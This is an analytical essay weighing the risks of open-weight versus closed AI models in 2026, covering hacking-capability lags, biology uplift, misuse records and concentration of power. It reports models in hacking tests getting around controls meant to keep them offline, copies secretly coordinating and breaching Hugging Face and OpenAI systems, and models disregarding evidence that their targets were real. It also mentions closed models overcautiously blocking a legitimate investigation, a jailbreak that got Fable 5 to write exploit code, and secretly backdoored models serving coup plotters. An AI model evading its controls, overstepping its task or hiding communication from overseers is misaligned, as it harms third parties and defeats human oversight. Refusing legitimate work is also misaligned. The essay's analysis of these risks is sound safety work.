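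How much an open release adds to misuse depends heavily on what it is compared with. Moonshot said in October 2026 that it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It had removed material about hacking from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81.0 percent on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But any open model that trails the best closed one meets Moonshot's standard, however dangerous it is. Criminals can't freely use the best closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models most capable of hacking, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes. A fairer comparison is with the best model a criminal could use, which for many criminals is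 the previous open one. By this measure K3.1 Pro did add something, because it outperformed its predecessor even with the hacking material removed.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues point out that this comparison can miss risk that builds up over many releases, each of which may add only a little. For example, if each of ten releases raised the number of successful attacks by a hypothetical 5 percent over the level just before it, the total increase would be 63 percent, even though no single release looked alarming. Comparing the number of attacks after each release with the number at a fixed date, such as the start of 2025, would reveal the total. It wouldn't show which developer should have stopped, and a fair count would also have to include whatever defenders had gained from the same ten models.

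### How far behind are open models?

The capability lag is a rough guide to marginal risk because it measures how long an ability is available only through developers who can monitor its use. Besides AISI, the main sources for estimates of the lag are Epoch AI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

AISI tested hacking in two ways. In the first, models got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen of the tasks were within reach of a technical person with little security experience, and eight were at the level of someone with ten years of it. In the second, models tried to break into a simulated company network of about 20 computers, an attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. To measure how far open models lagged behind closed ones, AISI looked for earlier closed models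 with similar results. It found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, which has since narrowed to 4 to 7 months.

Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines many *benchmarks*, or standard tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. For hacking, they used a similar index built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build an *exploit*, a working attack on a flaw in software. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026 the best open model on this index was GLM-5.3.

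| Measurement | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | Best available each day | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
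| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, mostly exploits | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These results don't show whether open models lag more in hacking than in general ability. Epoch's figures suggest they do, while CAISI's suggest the opposite. Part of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch's general estimate counts the model as caught up if its score is close enough that the gap might be chance. If Epoch had required a higher score, its average lag would have been six months instead of four. Epoch also averages the lag over every day, including days when the best open model is already months old, whereas AISI compares release dates.

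Open models did better on AISI's short tasks than on the long attack, where a model must plan and recover from mistakes over many steps. AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind and can't tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or lack of persistence.

All these figures could also be biased. Epoch AI warns that its general estimate may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed developers don't release all their best models. AISI, by contrast, made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably slightly underestimates them.

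The lag also shows no clear trend. AISI found a shorter lag in hacking than the year before, but Epoch's figure for the general lag rose from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The best new releases can still come close. Raschka put the lag at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot introduced in October.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Open models can be a short time behind closed ones and still be much less capable if the best closed models have suddenly improved. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were among the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The open models in AISI's July comparison matched closed models from before those advances.

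Kimi K3 was an early test of whether open models could follow the leading ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. A model scores higher the closer it gets to full control of the target. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 24 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

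K3 did better on AISI's simulated network. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way into the network. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be much harder to attack.

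The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas K3's safeguards were on and didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The difference in scores therefore exaggerates how much more a closed model would help a criminal. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's safeguards may also explain part of K3's weakness. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as the White House alleges, those answers would have included little advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks it.

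The next open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, closed much of the gap. Z.ai trained it specifically to find security flaws, and in August delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's score two months earlier, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent, slightly above Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. So GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws, which defenders also need to do, but not at building exploits.

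Two later tests suggest how useful GLM-5.3 would be to an attacker. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview less than five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 longer attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

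Price also affects marginal risk, because attackers who pay less can try more often. At the developers' list prices, a full-length attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker could buy about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

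### Attackers and defenders in software

Advocates of open release argue that the same abilities help people protect their systems. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion by OpenAI's models. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that open release helps small security teams and open-source developers, who would otherwise depend on a few closed-model companies. Moonshot says open models also let organizations check old systems that get little attention. Security companies also want such models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work.

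Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, thinks Delangue exaggerates. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and that hospitals can't adapt that quickly. A defender has to find a flaw, fix it, test the fix and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

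Defenders can also benefit from a powerful model before its developer releases it widely. Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview, and these organizations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, one of the organizations, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Restricted access gave these defenders a head start they wouldn't have had if Anthropic had published the weights on the first day.

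But Anthropic chose who got that head start, and a volunteer who maintains a little-known program or a hospital's two-person IT department was unlikely to be chosen. An open model may be the first they can use that is good enough to search their own systems, but criminals get it on the same day.

The balance therefore depends a lot on how fast a defender can act. Mozilla can ship a fix to its users within days, and GLM-5.3 needed between 12 and 48 hours to attack each version of Firefox, so faster updates could remove much of the attacker's advantage. A hospital that can't restart its scanners without canceling appointments may take months to install a similar fix. Wide release probably helps organizations like Mozilla about as much as it helps attackers. It is more dangerous for organizations like the hospital, which can use the model to find flaws in their systems but can't fix them in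 time.

### Biology

The argument that wide access helps defenders is weaker for biology than for software, because human bodies can't be patched the way software can. The evidence that AI helps attackers is also weaker, because a biological weapon requires materials and laboratory skill as well as information.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested how much AI helps with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet-only group.

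The AI group did somewhat better on parts of the work. In that group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, though the difference could be due to chance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a participant about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. But so few people finished in either group that it can't rule out that AI doubled a small chance of success.

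Written tests from the same period had suggested a greater danger. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) asked models and virologists practical questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 answered 44 percent correctly, while the experts averaged 22 percent on questions chosen to suit their specialties. A model can evidently outscore specialists and still be little help to a beginner, who may not know what to ask, may not notice a mistake, or may lack manual skill. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of biological attacks based only on how well models answer questions.

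The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which can work through long tasks on their own and could correct a beginner's mistakes more persistently. Hong and colleagues also didn't test whether AI helps trained biologists, who would start with the skills that the participants lacked. Developers' own tests had already become less reassuring in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

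Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was one of those models. By January 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored higher than Opus 4 on Epoch AI's general index, 148 to 143. The index doesn't measure knowledge of biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results. K2.5 may therefore have been less useful than Opus 4 to someone planning a biological attack. But if open models catch up with closed ones in biology as quickly as they do elsewhere, safeguards on a closed model keep its abilities from the public for only a few months.

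OpenAI directly estimated marginal risk before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as they could make it at harmful biological tasks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the copy still did worse than o3, a closed model, and added at most slightly to what other open models could do. This supported OpenAI's decision to publish. Because the estimate used other open models as a baseline, the objection about small increments applies here too.

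Amodei's point that a vaccine takes longer to make than a virus is hard to rebut. An open model might help a laboratory in a poorer country design a test or a vaccine, but someone would still have to run the trials and build the factories. Ordinary people couldn't use their own copies to protect themselves from a virus the way a company can use one to check its software. Howard argues that well-meaning users greatly outnumber malicious ones, but this matters less when a single attack could harm millions.

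Attackers also face physical obstacles, and governments can add to them without controlling any model. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers are buying, and Howard himself wanted governments to secure benchtop DNA printers. These measures work equally well whether an attacker uses an open model, a closed model or a textbook. If they were strict everywhere, a model's advice would add much less risk. Few scientists need the most dangerous biological knowledge, so restricting it until then would hinder medicine much less than restricting hacking knowledge would hinder computer security.

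### Misuse on record

Researchers have linked open models to real attacks, but it is usually hard to tell how much the published weights contributed. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that hacking groups tied to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work and to develop malware. The groups may have grown for other reasons over the same period. They could probably have used a Chinese company's hosted service or an unpublished model instead, so publishing DeepSeek's weights may have added little to what they could do.

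Criminals without government backing are a better test of marginal risk. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing in June 2026 how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. Axios reported in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Open-source agent software can also run on a closed model, so that case isn't clear evidence against open weights.

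The clearest harm from open models is sexual images of real people made without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that open image generators had made these images easier to produce. An attacker needs no rare materials or skills, the victims have few defenses, and closed services can block many such requests.

Criminals and spies misuse closed models too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organizations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Its safeguards failed to prevent the attacks, but its staff detected the campaign, closed the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, the model's developer could not have detected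 the campaign, cut off access or warned the victims.

This also makes it hard to compare misuse of open and closed models by counting cases. Developers of closed models can read what attackers ask their models and publish reports about it, so that misuse is more likely to become known. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that defenders will learn less about how sophisticated attackers use AI as those attackers leave hosted services.

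Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, pointed out on October 6, 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is a short time to discover and investigate an intrusion, and investigators who find one often can't tell which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all. Investigators can still count victims, and a sharp rise in successful attacks on small organizations after a capable model's release would be evidence of added harm, even if nobody could trace any of the attacks to that model.

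## Does wide diffusion make misaligned AI more likely or harder to stop?

A powerful AI system could do harm even if nobody misused it, by pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. This risk depends less on how many people are malicious than on how many organizations build, modify and run capable models. As more organizations do so, one of them is more likely to make a serious mistake, flawed copies become harder to withdraw, and more parties have to agree before the industry can slow down. But wide diffusion also lets more people look for flaws and makes the world less dependent on any one design.

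### The chance that somebody fails

Suppose each developer of highly capable models has the same probability, *p*, of a serious failure, such as losing control of a system that goes on to do great damage. Each developer then avoids failure with probability 1 − *p*. If one developer's failure has no bearing on another's, all *n* developers avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one fails is:

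*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is 2 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 percent, with three developers and 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent, with thirty. To bring the risk from thirty developers down to 6 percent, each one's chance of failure would have to fall to a tenth of its original value, or 0.2 percent. One careless developer can also add more risk than several careful ones. If two of the three developers had a 2 percent chance of failure and the third had a 20 percent chance, the total would be about 23 percent.

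In practice, developers' failures are correlated, because they train models in similar ways, copy each other's techniques and sometimes hire the same testers. Suppose half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share. Compared with independent failures, the chance that at least one of thirty developers fails then falls from 45 to 27 percent, but the chance that all of them fail together rises from practically zero to 1 percent.

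Most of the thirty would also have weaker models than the leaders. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. A weaker model can probably do less damage when it goes wrong. If 27 followers each had a 0.2 percent chance of a serious failure, they would raise the total chance from 6 to only 11 percent.

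| Assumption | 3 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, 2% each | 6% | 45% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a shared flaw | 4% | 27% |
| All the risk comes from a shared flaw | 2% | 2% |
| Three leaders at 2% each, any others at 0.2% | 6% | 11% |

The followers pose less risk partly because they lag behind the leaders, and within about a year they will have models as capable as today's leading ones. That delay helps if the leaders use it to find dangerous flaws and publish fixes, but it helps much less if the followers don't adopt them. Bengio and Kankanhalli's group writes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. As the number of developers grows, more organizations have to take precautions they may find expensive.

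The formula also leaves out how bad each failure is. Suppose thirty developers each serve a thirtieth of the world's users, and a failure harms only the users of the developer that failed. A failure is more likely than with one developer serving everyone, but each one does a thirtieth of the harm, so the expected harm is the same. Many people would prefer the thirty smaller risks, because a failure at the single developer would harm everyone at once and leave no comparable system to help with the recovery.

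This comparison no longer holds if a misaligned system can harm people who never used it, for instance by breaking into other organizations' computers. The harm then doesn't depend on the developer's market share, and each additional developer adds to the total risk. The danger of wide diffusion therefore depends heavily on how far the damage from one failure can spread.

### The unilateralist's curse

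A similar calculation applies to deliberate choices, such as whether to publish a model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the harm would exceed the benefit, but one disagrees and goes ahead, which affects the whole world. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*, where any member of a group can act alone and so the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

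In this model, an action has a true value, which each member of the group estimates with random error. Everyone wants what is best for the world and acts only if their own estimate is positive. If publishing an AI model would do one unit of harm, and developers' errors have a standard deviation of one unit, a single developer would wrongly judge publication worthwhile 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is about 50 percent with four developers and over 99 percent with thirty, even if none of them is reckless or selfish.

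Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is worse when nobody can undo the action, as with publishing weights. They recommend a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. Developers could first share their evidence and reasoning. If they still disagreed, or could not talk, each could ask why it might be the only one in favor. The most likely explanation is often that it has overestimated the benefits. In one of the paper's examples, a member of a group of four should act only if the estimated benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero.

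A reply on the forum LessWrong, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that people who acted alone have often done great good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Fear of punishment and the wish to fit in already hold people back, so there may be too little independent action. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have improved history on balance.

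The reply is more persuasive about dissent in general than about the most capable models. It makes an exception for weapons technology, on the grounds that people should be especially cautious there, and most of its examples did not put the whole world at risk. But conformity works poorly if the group consists of a few companies that sell closed models. Their agreement that nobody should publish is weak evidence, because they all profit from that conclusion. A group that included academics, customers and governments of countries without frontier companies would be a better check.

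The model also leaves out profit. A developer that publishes to win users may go ahead even if it suspects the release will do more harm than good. Commercial pressure can therefore make harmful releases more likely than honest mistakes alone would.

### Slowing down together

The curse also works in reverse when everyone has to take part, because one member can spoil the result. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr stays in the underworld.

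The kind of coordinated slowdown that "Pacing the Frontier" aims to make possible is harder to achieve with more developers. If each developer has a 95 percent chance of joining and keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 86 percent with three developers and only 21 percent with thirty. These figures are too pessimistic if the developers are unequal, because an agreement can survive some defections by developers that are far behind. They are too optimistic if one developer's refusal makes the others leave.

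Training a more capable successor to a published model still takes thousands of chips, so an agreement to pause development would mainly have to bind organizations with that much computing power, not everyone who downloads a model. But published weights give those organizations a more advanced starting point and shorten the time the leaders can pause before others catch up. With followers 3 to 12 months behind, a pause by the leaders alone would keep the frontier where it is for about that long.

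A single dominant developer could slow down without anyone else's agreement, but if it refused, others would have little power to force it to. A few developers could agree to slow down more easily than many could, but they might not want to.

### Withdrawing a flawed model

Developers often discover how a model behaves only after people start using it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

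Being able to recall a model matters because later models can be much safer. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise in which the only way to succeed was to attack a system outside the agreed limits. Its Mythos 5 model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic can retire Mythos 5 once it has a better model, but if it had published the weights, people could have kept running it for years.

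The problem is somewhat milder than it is with deliberate misuse, because a hospital that learns its model has a dangerous flaw has good reason to replace it, while a criminal wants to keep a model without safeguards. But the hospital may never find out about the flaw. Casper and colleagues explain that developers alter and republish one another's versions of open models, and that researchers struggle to track where the copies end up. A business that bought a product built on a model altered several times may not know which company trained the original.

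Those alterations can create flaws too. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) describes models that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure computer code. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, which nobody had trained them to do. Customers can also fine-tune some closed models, but the vendor can test the results and switch them off. With open weights, anyone who fine-tunes a model becomes a small-scale developer, so the *n* in the formula may be in the thousands. Most of these people have weak models and modest ambitions, and few have the staff to test for unintended behavior.

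Closed weights also make it easier to stop a model that tries to spread. A misaligned closed model would first have to copy its weights out of the company's computers. If the weights were already public, it would need only enough computing power to run another copy. Getting that computing power is still a serious obstacle for the largest models, which need dozens of chips, but not for those that fit on one or two machines.

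### Studying alignment on open weights

Advocates of openness have a good answer to part of this argument, which is that outsiders who study open models can make every developer's models safer. With a model's weights, researchers can record and change the calculations inside it, retrain it, and publish the whole experiment for others to repeat, whereas users of a closed model can see only its answers and whatever reasoning the developer displays. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Bengio and Clare's group reports that closed developers frequently adopt safety techniques first developed on open models.

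The Swiss model Apertus 1.5, for example, was released in 2026 with a copy from each stage of its training, so outsiders can check which stage made it too cautious. Excessive caution is only a nuisance, but researchers could trace more dangerous behavior in the same way.

Anthropic faced a harder version of this task when it investigated Mythos 5's behavior. Its staff read the model's written reasoning, restarted episodes partway through with altered evidence, and examined the model's internal activity. They found that Mythos 5 tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing with its task, but they couldn't trace this to a single cause in its training. Outside researchers can't look for the cause without Anthropic's permission. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, obtained wide access to records and staff under an eight-week agreement that could be extended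 only if both sides agreed.

This supports giving outsiders more access, though not necessarily publishing every model. Many alignment problems appear in models that are already public, where researchers can study them at no extra risk. For problems that appear only in the most capable models, the kind of secure access that Asawa and Gonzalez propose might be enough. Publishing a frontier model's weights helps alignment research most when developers refuse such access or grant it only to researchers they expect to be friendly.

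Openness could also keep the world from depending on a single design. When Hugging Face investigated its July intrusion, the leading closed models blocked the work and an open Chinese model did it instead. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, concluded that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret," according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The episode shows that a model with different restrictions can be useful in an emergency. But the closed models blocked the work because their safeguards were overcautious, so the episode is weaker evidence that having a variety of models would contain a misaligned one.

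Open weights don't guarantee a variety of models. Thousands of organizations may hold copies of the same few models, and a flaw in the original can persist in all the versions people build from it. Most of what American companies spend on open models, for example, goes to Moonshot's Kimi. A few developers that train their own models in different ways offer more protection against a shared flaw than thousands of businesses that fine-tune Kimi.

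### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real organizations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The most elaborate case was the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in an internal test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Many copies that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages and divided up the work. They reached Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

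The other known cases were simpler. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) first described this as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and changed its view, concluding that the models had disregarded evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta also blamed a faulty setup for its model's breach, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026).

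These incidents count against the idea that a few well-funded companies with closed models can be trusted to handle AI safely. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. At OpenAI, one team noticed some of the unauthorized communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. Having few developers keeps *n* low in the formula but doesn't by itself lower *p*.

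The incidents also show that failures at different developers can share a cause. One outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google got out. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model did too, separately from the attack on Hugging Face. Irregular told The Record that the three companies' incidents known at that point came from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Four rivals therefore shared one weak point. Having more developers would not have removed it if they had also hired Irregular, which tests open models too. More independent testers would have helped, whether the models were open or closed.

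Central control was useful once the companies discovered the problem. OpenAI locked away the weights of the main model involved and delayed its training of new frontier models. Anthropic halted its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for other cases. Nobody could run such a search for an open model, because its users keep their own records or none at all.

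But control did not lead to quick discovery or disclosure. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January and came to light in August. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* reports that Google kept its incidents quiet for months, until *The Wall Street Journal* wrote about them. The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the company's own *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16. OpenAI began investigating three days later, after an alert on its own systems.

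The incidents are limited evidence about the most feared kinds of misalignment. Anthropic found that its models never pursued a goal beyond the assigned exercise and never tried to hide what they had done. The companies had also told the models to hack something and had turned off or reduced the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use and that the safeguards on its released products would add protection if it occurred.

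That reassurance applies less to open weights, since anyone who runs a copy can leave the safeguards off. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. If one of them misbehaved on a private machine, outsiders might learn of it only if a victim noticed. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations in its first report, and neither had noticed.

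## How dangerous is it to leave advanced AI in a few hands?

The breakouts of 2026 were accidents, but the people who run AI companies, or officials able to command them, could also deliberately use advanced AI to take political power. Cheap open models limit what a dominant company can charge, but lower prices would not stop a group that controls the police and the army from canceling an election.

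### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the fastest way this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to hold the streets, officials to carry out their orders, and technicians to keep the telephones working. Any of them could refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

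Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, each with a 90 percent chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If copies of one AI model replace the commanders, they will probably all respond the same way, so the plotters' chance is close to 90 percent. These figures are invented, and real commanders don't decide independently because they watch each other, but replacing many separate decisions with one removes most of the opportunities for a plot to fail.

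Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect advanced AI to help plotters in three ways:

- A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that one person.
- People inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them. It would behave normally in tests and act on their behalf only after an army or ministry had come to depend on it.
- A few insiders could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design.

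Replacing an army with AI is still far off, because it would take machines that can do soldiers' physical work. Exclusive access to advanced AI already exists in a mild form, as with Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's unreleased models, though neither company used these to seek political power.

AI could also make coups harder. A developer can train a model to refuse unlawful orders, and plotters can't coerce it by threatening its family, as they can with a person. But whoever controls the training may be one of the plotters, and can remove that refusal.

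### When a state no longer needs its people

People could also lose power without anyone planning to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens pay most of the taxes, staff the offices and fight the wars, and even a dictator needs people to run the secret police. States that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend the vote.

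If AI did most of the work, governments could raise most of their revenue from the profits of AI companies. Automated police and surveillance could stop protests before they grew. A government could then ignore its citizens with little risk. Elections might continue, but officials would rely on AI to draft and interpret laws that voters couldn't follow. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which get their money from sources such as oil and tend to be less accountable to their people.

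Norway is a counterexample to a simple version of this argument. It became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had free elections, independent courts and a strong press. A country with such institutions may be able to keep them after its government stops needing workers, although Norway still needs people to staff its police and army. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes arguments like this one for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument is a forecast, since in late 2026 most governments still depend on taxes on people's work and spending.

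Gradual disempowerment can happen even if AI isn't controlled by a few companies. If thousands of employers and government agencies download free models and use them in place of staff, citizens lose the same bargaining power, and perhaps sooner because the models cost less. Distributing AI widely could therefore make a coup harder but this slower loss of influence more likely.

### The June order

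When an economy depends on a few AI suppliers, a government can control much of its AI by pressuring those companies. In 2026 the Trump administration pressured Anthropic twice, under three laws.

| Action | Legal basis | Started | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | June 12, 2026 | Commerce lifted it on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1 |
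| Supply-chain designation under defense procurement law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Hegseth announced it on February 27, 2026 | A California judge blocked it in March and ruled it unlawful in August |
| Supply-chain designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | March 3, 2026 | An appeals court upheld it, 2–1, on September 25 |

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to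 *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Giving the government's side in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks says Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order removed very little danger, since attackers could get the same help from a Chinese model.

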